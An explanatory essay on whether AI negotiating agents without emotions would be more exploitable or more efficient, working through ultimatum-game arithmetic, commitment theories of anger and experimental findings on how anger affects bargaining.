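# Would AI negotiators without emotions be more exploitable or more efficient?

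## What would it mean for a negotiator to have no emotions?

An AI negotiating agent is a program that makes and answers offers for someone without asking that person at each step. Today it usually runs on a large language model, which is trained on a vast body of text to generate more text. The owner gives the agent instructions in ordinary language, such as "buy this used laptop, pay no more than $500, stay polite, and finish by Friday." The agent then exchanges messages with the seller, or with the seller's own agent, until one side accepts or gives up. Some owners specify a first offer and a walk-away price, but others write little more than "get the best deal you can", in which case the outcome depends on the bargaining habits the model learned in training.

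Human bargainers get angry at bad offers and sometimes give up money by walking away. A program that doesn't get angry should therefore close deals that people would reject. But it may also be easier to exploit, because, according to an older argument in economics, it is risky to push a bargainer with a known temper too far. Both claims can be true of the same agent, as a bargaining game over ten dollars illustrates.

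### One cent out of ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, here $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. There is no haggling and no second round. Suppose both players are AI agents that care only about money, meaning that each ranks outcomes only by its own payout.

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which Apt and Simon (2022) present as a short algorithm in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. The algorithm starts at a decision that ends the game, picks the option that gives the deciding player the most, and replaces the decision with that option's result. It repeats this until only the first move is left. With offers in whole cents, the responder has 1,001 possible decisions, one for each offer from nothing to $10. It accepts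 $3 because the alternative is nothing, and it accepts 50 cents or even one cent for the same reason. It is indifferent only when the offer is zero.

The proposer therefore looks down a list on which every offer from one cent upwards ends in a deal, and it picks the cheapest. If the responder turns down zero, the proposer offers one cent and keeps $9.99. If the responder settles the tie by accepting, the proposer offers nothing at all. Apt and Simon, who count in percentages, arrive at the same pair of solutions, with 99 or 100 per cent going to the proposer. (People play quite differently: Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, put typical offers at 40 to 50 per cent.)

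The responder's greed explains why it would accept a cent, but the proposer's decision to offer only a cent depends on knowing that the responder is greedy. Apt and Simon therefore assume in their derivation that each player knows the other is a maximiser, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

A responder that cares only about money can announce a minimum offer, but its threat to refuse anything lower is not credible, meaning the proposer has no reason to expect the responder to carry it out. *Ultimatum game* (2023), a paper on the role of regret in bargaining, includes a version with only two possible offers that makes the problem easy to see. Suppose the offers are $5 and $1, and the responder declares that it will take the $5 and refuse the $1. If the proposer believes this, it offers $5, because a refusal would leave it with nothing. Neither side can then do better by changing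 its own plan alone, which makes the pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But if the proposer offers $1 anyway, the responder takes it, because it cares only about money and $1 is better than nothing.

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) distinguishes between two meanings of "threat", a message announcing harm and the harmful action itself, which the rules of the game allow. Every responder can take the harmful action by refusing an offer. An AI agent can also write the message, for free and in any tone its owner likes. Between players who care only about money, the message has no effect because it doesn't change the payoffs that follow a low offer.

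A commitment would help. This means binding oneself in advance to an action that one might not want to take when the time comes. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay above a certain price. The same method works with the ten dollars. Suppose the responder signs a contract to pay an outsider $5 if it ever accepts less than $4. Accepting $3.99 would then lose it $1.01, so a responder that cares only about money refuses. A proposer that has seen the contract offers $4 and keeps $6. A proposer that has not seen it may offer one cent, which the responder would refuse, so the contract costs the responder a cent. Schelling regards a commitment as a needless loss of flexibility if there is no way to make it evident to the other side.

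### Efficient and exploitable at once

The surplus is the total gain available from a deal. In the ultimatum game it is the whole $10. In the laptop sale, if the buyer would pay up to $500 and the seller would accept as little as $400, it is $100. A way of bargaining is efficient if it realises a large share of the surplus, whoever ends up with the money. In both examples, an impasse, meaning a negotiation that ends without a deal, loses the whole surplus. Güth and Kocher point out that only a refusal can cause inefficiency in the ultimatum game, since the sum is fixed and any accepted split uses all of it.

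A bargainer is exploitable if it gets little against an opponent that knows how it bargains and plays the best reply. For a responder in this game, exploitability depends only on *m*, the smallest offer it will accept. If the offer is at least *m*, the players share the full $10, and otherwise both get nothing. A proposer that knows *m* offers exactly *m*, so the responder gets *m*. For the agent that accepts any positive offer, *m* is one cent, or zero if it also accepts an offer of nothing.

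That agent is fully efficient because it never causes an impasse, and almost fully exploitable because the other side can hold it to 0.1% of the money. So a negotiator can be both efficient and exploitable. Schelling drew a similar distinction between the "efficiency" side of bargaining, where the parties look for changes that help both, and the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other.

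Nor does a responder have to give up efficiency to become less exploitable. It depends on what the proposer believes, as four cases with a floor of $4 show:

| Responder's actual rule | What the proposer believes | Offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Surplus realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything | Accepts anything | $0.01 | $9.99 | $0.01 | 100% |
| Refuses below $4 | Refuses below $4 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 | 100% |
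| Refuses below $4 | Accepts anything | $0.01 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Accepts anything | Refuses below $4 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 | 100% |

If the proposer knows the minimum offer a responder will accept, that minimum moves $3.99 from the proposer to the responder and wastes nothing. A proposer who doesn't know it may offer too little, and then the entire sum is lost. A responder that would accept anything but convinces the proposer it has a higher minimum does as well as one that really has it, so bluffing is tempting and proposers should be wary of announced minimums.

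Once an offer has been made, whatever its size, an agent that accepts it does at least as well as one that refuses it. A minimum acceptable offer can therefore benefit an agent only by changing the offers it receives, and it can do that only if proposers can distinguish agents that have a minimum from agents that merely claim to have one. Much of the argument about emotion is about how proposers could tell the difference.

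The ultimatum game can make an agreeable agent look more efficient than it would be elsewhere, because the sum is fixed and there is no better deal to discover. Schelling illustrates the efficiency side of bargaining with an insurer that might save money, and please the client too, by paying cash instead of repairing the client's car. If the client's agent accepts the first repair offer, the two sides reach a deal but may miss that gain. An insurer who knew exactly what each option was worth to the client would find the cash solution unaided and could keep the gain. An insurer who didn't know would have to learn it from the client's objections, which an agent that accepts everything never raises. In bargains over several things at once, accepting every offer therefore guarantees a deal but not an efficient one.

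### Feeling, showing and refusing

A negotiator "without emotions" could be one that feels nothing, one that shows no emotion, or one that has no stable tendency to refuse bad offers even when refusing leaves it worse off. In an angry person, the feeling, the display and the refusal usually occur together, so people rarely need to distinguish them. A program can easily have one without the others.

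In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) regard human emotions as algorithms that weigh costs against benefits. Fear, for example, keeps us from predators, and anger prepares us to fight for resources. On that account, whether a program has anger would largely depend on what the program does. Many people instead use "emotion" to mean a felt experience, and whether any machine has such experiences is an open question. The bargaining argument doesn't depend on the answer, because backward induction uses only which offers the responder would refuse. A proposer that knows this gains nothing from also knowing whether refusing feels painful.

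A vending machine is a cruder example of the same point. It will not release a $2 drink for $1.90, even when its owner would still profit. People don't think it refuses out of resentment, and they don't try to haggle with it.

Showing anger is separate again, since people can refuse an unfair offer without showing anger to the proposer. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports experiments with the impunity game, an altered ultimatum game in which a refusal wipes out only the responder's own share and the proposer keeps the rest. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders still refused unfair offers, against 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. A similar proportion refused in a private variant, where refusing could not convey their anger to the proposer. These people were disposed to refuse even without an audience, but this did nothing for them in that setting,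 since a proposer who loses nothing by a refusal has no reason to offer more.

A language model can also display anger without being disposed to refuse. If told to sound furious, it will write furious messages, but it may then accept one cent. Some research holds that the two go together more reliably in people. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* treats the angry face as an honest signal of a commitment the person already has. Reed and DeScioli argue that the commitment and its display depend on each other. Anger may commit a person inwardly to carrying out a threat, but others must be able to see that commitment for it to influence them. Schelling had noticed that a bargainer might pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage to himself, and he thought this pretence would come most easily to people who really were vengeful.

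The argument that anger protects a bargainer therefore depends on the bargainer's disposition to refuse offers, and displays of anger matter as evidence of that disposition. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, a player's anger is a single weight, θ, on the wish to hurt whoever caused a disappointment. A player with θ set to zero maximises money and accepts one cent. If θ is large enough, a player who expected a better offer will refuse, even at a loss. The equations have no term for what anger feels like, and a programmer could give an AI agent a positive θ by typing it in.

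One experiment with machines comes close to isolating the disposition. Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022), in *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, trained simple learning programs as proposers. Each program could offer anything from nothing to the whole sum in steps of ten per cent. Its only feedback was whether the responder accepted, and it shifted towards the offers that had earned the most. The responder was a formula that compared each offer with an expectation and accepted if the difference counted as a gain. To simulate a bad mood, the researchers increased the weight the formula gave to losses, which made it refuse low offers more often. They reduced that weight to simulate a good mood.

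The proposers settled on offering half to the neutral responder, 60 per cent to the one in a bad mood and 40 per cent to the one in a good mood. The responder was a formula that sent no messages and had no face, and hardly anyone would say it had feelings. The proposers offered more to the bad-mood version because it rejected offers more often, and it gained the extra share just as if it had been angry.

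Those proposers had a long time to find this out, though. They played 10,000 rounds against the neutral responder and 100,000 against each of the moody ones, and each responder followed the same formula throughout. An agent that meets a stranger once, to bargain over one laptop, has no such record. It has to judge the other side's disposition from something else, such as its reputation, the wording of its messages, or a view of its instructions. Schelling thought a human agent gained strength from instructions that were hard to change, provided the other party could see them. The owner of an AI agent can write a floor of $4 into its instructions in a few seconds, but the other agent ordinarily sees only the messages, and an agent with no floor can send the same ones.

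## How is anger supposed to protect a bargainer?

People, like programs, can have trouble convincing the other side that they will refuse an offer when refusing would leave them worse off. According to the commitment account of emotion, anger helps because it makes a person willing to refuse anyway and is visible to the other side, who can then expect a refusal and offer more.

### From tied hands to hot tempers

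The account grew out of Schelling's essay on bargaining, which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay is mostly about contracts, trade unions and legislatures, and its central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In one of the essay's examples, a driver goes so fast that he can no longer stop. If the other driver realises this, the other driver has to give way, because he has what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid the accident. A responder who cannot help refusing a bad offer puts the proposer in the same position, since only the proposer can then decide whether there will be a deal.

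Schelling paid special attention to threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. If the other side believes such a threat and gives in, the threatener doesn't have to act on it. A contract or a reputation can make the threat believable, and so can being visibly beside oneself. Schelling wrote that a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

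Reed and DeScioli credit Schelling with inventing a theory of the emotions by accident. Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1984) stated the idea compactly. Robert Frank then developed it into a full theory in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), which Collins (2012) summarises in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*. In Frank's account, guilt keeps people from cheating even when they would gain from it, so others can safely trade with them. Anger drives people to punish a cheat even when they lose more by doing so than they recover, so cheats look for easier victims.

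Anger seems a roundabout way to protect a bargainer, since someone who clearly saw the value of a reputation for toughness would punish cheats without it. Frank answers that people give too much weight to immediate gains and losses, and that anger evolved under this constraint. It gives them a motive to punish at the moment when punishing means a loss. Collins accepts most of this but thinks Frank underestimates the role of calculation, since people do adjust their honesty to the chance of being caught.

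Anger even has an advantage over the bet in Schelling's example, in which a house buyer would forfeit money to an outsider by paying too much. Schelling noted that the seller can pay the outsider a modest sum to release the buyer, but anger involves no outsider whom the seller could pay.

### What resentment is worth in dollars

In the ultimatum game over $10, a responder offered *x* dollars gets 10 − 2*x* less than the proposer, who keeps the rest. Suppose the responder cares about money but also resents this shortfall, and values the offer at

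*x* − *a*(10 − 2*x*)

where *a* measures how much each dollar of shortfall rankles. The formula is for offers up to half the sum. It is the part of a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) that deals with being worse off than someone else.

A refusal leaves both players with nothing, so there is no shortfall and the refusal is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts if *x* − *a*(10 − 2*x*) is at least zero. Collecting the terms in *x* gives *x*(1 + 2*a*) ≥ 10*a*, so the minimum acceptable offer is 10*a*/(1 + 2*a*). An offer of $3 shows how the responder's decision changes with *a*:

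| Resentment (*a*) | What an offer of $3 is worth to the responder | Minimum acceptable offer | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 (accept) | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| 1 | 3 − 1 × 4 = −1 (refuse) | $3.33 | $6.67 |
| 2 | 3 − 2 × 4 = −5 (refuse) | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| 10 | 3 − 10 × 4 = −37 (refuse) | $4.76 | $5.24 |

A proposer who knows *a* offers the minimum the responder will accept, so the deal always closes and the responder never acts on its resentment. With *a* at 2, the responder gets $4, while a responder who cared only about money would get a cent. The resentful responder ends up with more money but is no more satisfied, because it values $4 with a shortfall of $2 at exactly zero, the same as a refusal.

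Further increases in resentment gain the bargainer less and less. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 gains about $2.50, while raising it from 2 to 10 gains only 76 cents. Resentment alone can't secure more than half, because an even split leaves nothing to resent, so a bargainer who wants 70 per cent needs some other reason to refuse an even split.

Anger can protect a bargainer only if they also have something to destroy. In *Hold-Up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen studied deals in which one party invests first and the other can then exploit the investor. They found, in theory and in an experiment, that a taste for revenge helps only if the investor controls the proceeds. Without that control, an angry investor has nothing to withhold.

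### When nobody can see the temper

All of this assumes that the proposer knows *a*. Suppose instead that a share *p* of responders are resentful, with *a* = 2, and refuse anything below $4, that the rest would take one cent, and that proposers cannot tell them apart. Offering $4 always earns the proposer $6. Offering one cent earns $9.99 from the mild responders and nothing from the resentful ones, or 9.99(1 − *p*) on average. The two offers earn the same on average when *p* is about 40 per cent.

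If more than 40 per cent of responders are resentful, proposers offer everyone $4, including the mild responders, who would have accepted a cent. If fewer are, proposers offer everyone a cent, which the mild responders accept and the resentful ones refuse. So when proposers can't tell who is resentful, resentment protects mild responders at least as well as it protects resentful ones.

Economists have asked whether such a temper could persist. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, people act on whatever preferences they have, but the money they earn determines which preferences spread. When others can see *a*, resentment spreads, because a responder with *a* = 2 earns $4 while a mild one earns a cent.

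If proposers cannot see which responders are resentful, a few careless proposers are enough to undo the protection anger gives. Suppose most responders are resentful, so the usual offer is $4, but one proposer in twenty offers $1 regardless. Mild responders accept the $1 and average $3.85 a game, while resentful ones refuse it and average $3.80. If people gradually copy whoever earns more, the share of mild responders grows until fewer than 40 per cent are resentful, and then the usual offer drops to a cent for everybody. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001), and later Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), found more generally that when nobody can observe preferences, evolution in large populations tends to favour behaviour consistent with caring only about one's own payoff.

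Anger is harder to observe than a contract. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, distinguish subjective commitment, where backing out would only feel bad, from objective commitment, where backing out brings costs from outside. A bomber acting out of outrage may still falter at the last moment, while one who has recorded a video announcing the attack would face ostracism if he backed out. They argue that signals backed by outside costs are more reliable. In ordinary bargaining, a seller who doubts a buyer's anger can wait a day to see whether it passes, but a signed contract would be just as binding the next day.

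### The problem of fakers

If proposers pay more to people who look angry, mild people have a reason to look angry too. Frank replies that a display of anger can still be a useful signal when some people fake it, as long as faking is burdensome or difficult enough that the fakers do not greatly outnumber the people who are really angry.

In the ten-dollar game, an angry look can still protect responders when some of them are faking it. Suppose 20 per cent of responders are truly resentful and all of them look it. By the same calculation as before, a proposer facing an angry-looking responder should offer $4 as long as at least 40 per cent of such responders would really refuse a lower offer. Fakers can therefore make up as much as 30 per cent of all responders, since 20 out of every 50 angry-looking responders would then be truly resentful, which is 40 per cent.

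People will fake anger only if it costs them less than the $3.99 that looking angry is worth here. If faking it cost everyone a penny, everyone would do it. Only one angry face in five would then be genuine, and proposers would go back to offering a cent.

Frank thinks that honest people and cheats can coexist for similar reasons. If everyone is honest, nobody checks, so people can gain by cheating. If almost everyone cheats, the few honest people gain a great deal by seeking each other out. Collins is not fully convinced, because faking an emotion seems easy and many psychopaths come across as trustworthy. Cheats may fail only because people eventually find them out. In that case, their failure is due mostly to reputation, and facial expressions matter less than Frank supposed.

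Reed and DeScioli found that proposers seem to take an angry face as evidence that a demand is sincere when it is otherwise hard to believe. But an AI agent that bargains in text can write a furious message as easily as a polite one, so Frank's reply, which depends on anger being hard to fake, gives the reader very little reason to believe the message. Letting the other side inspect the agent's code might serve the same purpose as a hard-to-fake expression.

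### Does an angry player still play the same game?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object to the mathematics of Frank's theory. Frank tried to use guilt to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Ross and Dumouchel read this as a version of constrained maximisation, David Gauthier's idea (1986) that a rational player can adopt a policy of cooperating with like-minded players and keep to it even when cheating would earn more. They agree with Ken Binmore (1994) that this idea is incoherent.

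But the payoffs in a game are meant to include everything the player cares about. If guilt makes cheating unattractive, cheating no longer has the highest payoff, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If cheating still has the highest payoff with guilt included, a player who refrains is not maximising their payoff.

This objection doesn't apply to the resentment formula. To a responder with *a* = 1, accepting $3 is worth −1 and refusing is worth zero, so the responder refuses, and a proposer who knows *a* can use backward induction as usual. Anger changes the responder's payoffs but doesn't prevent the responder from choosing the better option. The objection does rule out the picture of a person who wants only the money, sees how to get it, and is held back by a temper. Fessler and Quintelier reject that picture too. They won't call an emotion a commitment "device", because this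 splits a person into a strategist and a separate self that has the feelings. For them a device is something a person does, as when an alcoholic tapes a demotion letter to the liquor cabinet to keep the shame fresh.

Ross and Dumouchel still think Frank had noticed something real. In their view, emotions are social signals rather than inner states. The meaning of these signals depends on cultural conventions, and people use them to settle which game they are playing. This can support cooperation in an assurance game, where each player is happy to cooperate if sure that the other will, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's main examples are about cooperation, but an angry outburst over a price could plausibly work the same way, by turning a haggle into a dispute about fairness. If so, a program's lack of feelings would matter less than whether others read its angry messages as they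 would read a person's.

### Anger as a demand for better treatment

In 2009, Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued for a rival view, that anger evolved to make other people take one's interests more seriously. *Social Emotions Are Governed by a Common Grammar of Social Valuation*, by Scrivner, Sznycer and colleagues, likewise describes anger as a way of correcting people who give one's welfare too little weight.

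Suppose a colleague gives your losses a weight of 20 cents on the dollar, so he counts each dollar you lose as 20 cents of his own. He will take $10 for himself as long as it costs you less than $50. If your anger raises the weight to 50 cents, he will take the $10 only if it costs you less than $20, even though you never threatened to wreck anything.

This view fits the fact that angry people usually want to stay in the relationship on better terms. *New psychology research shows that hatred is not just intense anger* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which anger motivated people to negotiate for better treatment, while hatred drove them to neutralise or remove a threat.

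The two accounts are compatible, since threatening to refuse is one way to make someone take you seriously, but they lead to different predictions about strangers and apologies. If anger is a commitment to refuse, it should help even against someone you will never meet again, and an apology without a better price should change little. A sincere apology should calm anger if it is a demand for more regard, and there is then much less to gain from getting angry at a stranger. For two AI agents that meet once to trade a used laptop, the commitment to refuse is more useful. Anger may not be able to increase an opponent's regard for the other side if its instructions give the other side's welfare no weight.

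### Threats that come true because people believe them

In the resentment formula, *a* is a fixed taste, so talk makes no difference. A responder with *a* = 2 will refuse $3 whether or not anyone has said so. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) points out that messages are as irrelevant when people have a fixed concern for fairness as when they care only about money, at least in games with only one backward-induction equilibrium. Yet people often threaten each other.

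Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, supply a model in which anger depends on expectations. A player's frustration is the gap between the payoff the player expected and the best one still available. If the player did no worse than expected, it is zero. The player then values an outcome at

own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money

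where θ is the player's proneness to anger.

Dufwenberg and colleagues apply this to a game over $20. In one version the first mover can share, which gives her $7 and the second mover $13, or grab, which leaves $17 for her and $3 for him. After a grab, the second mover can accept his $3 or punish her, which leaves both with nothing.

Suppose he expected her to share. He expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing is worth zero, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had thought there was only an even chance she would share, and planned to accept a grab, he would have expected $8. His frustration would be 5, and the θ needed to make him punish would double. If he expected the grab all along, he isn't frustrated and takes the $3, however high his θ is.

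The game therefore has two stable outcomes when the second mover's θ is large enough. In one, both players expect her to share, she does, and he would be angry enough to punish a grab. In the other, both expect her to grab, she does, and he accepts it. A threat can move them from the second outcome to the first. If he threatens to punish a grab, she believes him, and he believes that she does, he expects her to share. A grab would then frustrate him, so he would carry out the threat.

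A negotiator built with a large θ will still accept bad treatment if it expects to be treated badly. To be protected, it would also need high expectations, and its opponents would need to know about both its θ and its expectations.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory on 294 people at Virginia Tech. Each person kept one role for 20 rounds and was always paired with strangers. The cost of punishing ranged from $1 to $5, and in some games the first mover had to grab twice before the second mover could respond. In half of the sessions, second movers could send the first mover a message in their own words, and just over half of the messages contained a threat.

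First movers shared in 58 per cent of games with messages and 41 per cent without. In the simpler, two-stage game, they shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. When first movers grabbed, second movers who had threatened punished them 43 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had not. Messages raised the pair's joint earnings by $1.05 on average, though only the senders gained and the receivers lost.

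Comparing sessions with and without messages gives firmer evidence than comparing second movers who threatened with those who didn't, because second movers chose whether to threaten. Those who did may already have been readier to punish. The researchers partly addressed this with a statistical model that compares each person's choices across rounds, and the link between threatening and punishing remained. Still, people may have threatened in the rounds when they already felt like punishing.

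When first movers grabbed despite a threat, second movers failed to carry it out more than half the time. In the $7 version, grabbing pays more on average unless the chance of punishment is above 10/17, or 59 per cent. Across the five versions this break-even point runs from 53 to 67 per cent, well above the 43 per cent of threats that second movers carried out. First movers in the sessions with messages put the chance of punishment at 60 per cent on average, so the threats may have worked partly because first movers overestimated that chance. The 43 per cent probably understates the risk of punishment, though, because first movers grabbed most often when punishment was expensive and second movers were less willing to punish.

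Other experiments have found similarly uneven results. The 2019 version of the paper describes one by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson (2004) in which people who had made threats had five chances in total to carry one out and did so once. In another, threats raised contributions to a common fund but became less effective with repetition. However, responders in ultimatum games who threatened to reject low offers received more and rejected more.

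Anger also may not explain the punishments at Virginia Tech. In *Promises and Punishment*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) find results consistent with the theory for promises as well, which supports the link between disappointed expectations and punishment. But Ellingsen and Johannesson explained their own data by a taste for fairness combined with a wish to be consistent, and someone who dislikes going back on their word would also punish more often after a threat. A first mover deciding whether to grab would face the same refusal whether it came from anger or from a wish to be consistent.

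## Does anger pay when people bargain, and must it be real?

According to the commitment account, angry people refuse bad offers even when refusing leaves them worse off, and opponents who see that they are angry offer them more. Researchers have mostly tested these two claims separately. Ultimatum games show how often people refuse offers and why. Staged negotiations, often with a program secretly playing one side, show how people treat an angry opponent.

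### How often people refuse

Werner Güth ran the first ultimatum experiment with two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, after the organisers of a 1977 workshop gave him 1,000 German marks to spend on research. Güth and Kocher recall that earlier bargaining experiments usually let people talk face to face, so attraction, signalling or an old acquaintance could affect the result. Güth wanted to exclude these influences as far as possible, so an angry responder in his game could show anger only by refusing the offer.

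Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* lists the results of the ultimatum game experiment that Güth and his students published in 1982. Twenty-one proposers divided sums of up to 10 marks. They offered 37 per cent on average, and seven of them offered half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. Practice had moved proposers slightly closer to the backward-induction solution, but responders refused five of the 21 offers.

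Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen later pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders refused 16 per cent of offers, so about one pair in six earned nothing from the game. Responders refused less often when the sum was larger, presumably because turning down a fifth of $1,000 costs far more than turning down a fifth of $10. Proposers also offered a smaller share of larger sums, as they would if they expected fewer refusals. Anger that weakens as the stakes rise gives people the least protection in their most important deals.

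At ordinary laboratory stakes, though, the refusals protect responders. Güth and Kocher report that people refuse low offers often enough that a proposer earns the most by offering 40 or 50 per cent.

Whether people see an offer as bad depends on what they think they are owed. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles in the mid-1980s, players paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly any proposers then split the money equally, and responders typically got around a third. This fits the idea that frustration depends on expectations, since someone who paid less for the weaker role has less reason to expect half.

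### Do people refuse because they are angry?

In *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) proposed that responders see a small offer as unfair, get angry and then refuse out of spite. In their large experiment, responders refused most often when they could judge whether the offer was fair and could hold the proposer responsible for it. Anger explained the refusals better than the belief that the offer was unfair did. But people who have already decided to refuse may also describe themselves as angry, so the link doesn't show which came first.

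Experiments avoid this problem when they put responders in a bad mood before any offer arrives, usually by showing them a film clip or asking them to recall an event. Nobandegani and colleagues cite five such experiments in which negative emotions made people less likely to accept low offers, and two in which positive emotions made them more likely to. The negative emotions included disgust and sadness, so the effect may not be specific to anger.

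Sanfey and colleagues compared offers from people with offers from a computer in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003). Each of 19 responders met ten supposed proposers, then lay in a brain scanner and answered ten offers that seemed to come from these people and ten from a computer. Each offer was a proposed split of $10. In each set, half of the offers were even splits, and the rest gave the responder $1, $2 or $3. The researchers had fixed all of the offers in advance.

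Responders refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, and responders with more activity there refused more often. Other studies link that region with anger and disgust, but also with pain and hunger, so the scans are consistent with anger but don't prove it.

The difference in refusals suggests that people might accept worse offers from an AI agent than from a human negotiator. But when an AI agent bargains for someone, refusing its offer denies the owner the deal, while refusing Sanfey's computer punished nobody. People who understand this may treat the agent's offer as they would the owner's.

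Some researchers doubt that anger drives the refusals at all. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) had people play 24 ultimatum games and 24 impunity games. In an impunity game, a refusal costs only the responder. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping 80 per cent without knowing which game they were in, so responders had no reason to expect better offers in one than in the other. Responders refused 33.3 per cent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game, although they reported being angrier in the impunity game.

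The researchers also measured activity in the muscles people use to frown, and found that it did not predict refusal. They concluded that people refuse in order to punish the proposer or even out the payoffs, and mostly accept when refusing would do neither.

The 6.5 per cent is far below the 30 to 40 per cent that *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports for impunity games. Buskens and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used prearranged offers, and participants who suspected this may have doubted that their decisions affected a real proposer. But participants in the newer experiment do not seem to have been very angry. Their average anger at unfair offers never rose above 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a game repeated 48 times may not provoke much feeling.

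Whatever their motive, responders rejected unfair offers slightly too rarely to deter them. A proposer who tries to keep 80 points and is rejected a third of the time averages about 53, more than the 50 from an even split.

### Letting off steam

People refuse offers less often when they can say that they are angry. Xiao and Houser, in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, ran one-shot ultimatum games over $20 with 148 pairs of students. In 86 pairs, the responder could send the proposer a written note along with the decision to accept or refuse. The note could not influence the offer, which the proposer had already made, and the two never played again.

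Most responders wrote a message, and 15 of the 19 who were offered 20 per cent or less wrote something negative. One accepted $4 and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Of those 19, 32 per cent refused, compared with 60 per cent of the 20 who got such offers and could not send a message.

The refusal rates determine what each offer earned the proposer on average:

| Offer to responder | Proposer keeps if accepted | Average earnings, no notes | Average earnings, with notes |
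|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $8 | $12 | about $10.80 | about $10.80 |
| $4 | $16 | $8.00 | $12.80 |
| $2 | $18 | $3.00 | $4.50 |

Offering $4 was a mistake without notes, because half of the responders refused it, but with notes only a fifth refused and it became the most profitable offer in the table. There were only 14 offers of $4 in one group and 15 in the other, and the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. Proposers don't seem to have foreseen the effect of notes, since their offers were about the same in both groups.

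The relief doesn't seem to come from the writing itself. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, a later experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, found that people punished less if the other player would learn how they felt, but not if they only expressed it in private. This counts against the idea that showing anger signals a coming refusal. For some people, telling the other side off is a substitute for refusing that doesn't require giving up the offer, and an opponent who knew this could offer them less.

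### What a display of anger can gain

Displays of anger raise offers in some settings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, 870 people took part in an online experiment on bargaining over $1.00, run by Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker. Each proposer read a responder's demand for either half or 70 per cent of the money and saw a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports that the angry face raised offers when the demand was for 70 per cent and made no difference when it was for half.

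The angry face added nothing to a demand for half, probably because proposers already believed that someone would turn down less. A demand for 70 per cent is harder to believe, because resentment alone would not make anyone refuse an even split.

An angry look is a useful sign only if it helps people predict who will refuse. For the experiment in *Predictably Angry*, researchers photographed responders before telling them anything about the ultimatum game. They then showed other people pairs of these photos, each with one responder who had refused a low offer and one who had accepted. The observers did only about 10 per cent better than guessing at picking out the one who refused, so a photograph taken beforehand contains some information about a person's temper, but very little.

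Gerben Van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead (2004) studied longer haggling instead of single offers, in a design that many later experiments copied. According to de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, participants thought they were negotiating with another participant through a computer, but a program made a fixed series of offers. Participants also believed that they had been given access by chance to reports of the opponent's intentions, without the opponent's knowledge. In rounds 1, 3 and 5, the report said that the opponent was angry or happy about the participant's last offer, or expressed no feeling.

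When the talks ended, always at round 6, people with an angry opponent had conceded more than people whose opponent expressed no emotion, and people with a happy opponent had conceded less. Van Kleef and his colleagues argue that people use emotion to estimate the other side's limit. An angry opponent seems to have a high minimum, so people concede to avoid an impasse.

The program felt nothing, but participants thought they were reading something their opponent did not know they could see, so they had no reason to suspect a bluff. The experiment therefore shows how anger affects bargaining when the other side believes it is sincere. A seller can more easily dismiss an angry message as a tactic if the buyer sends it directly.

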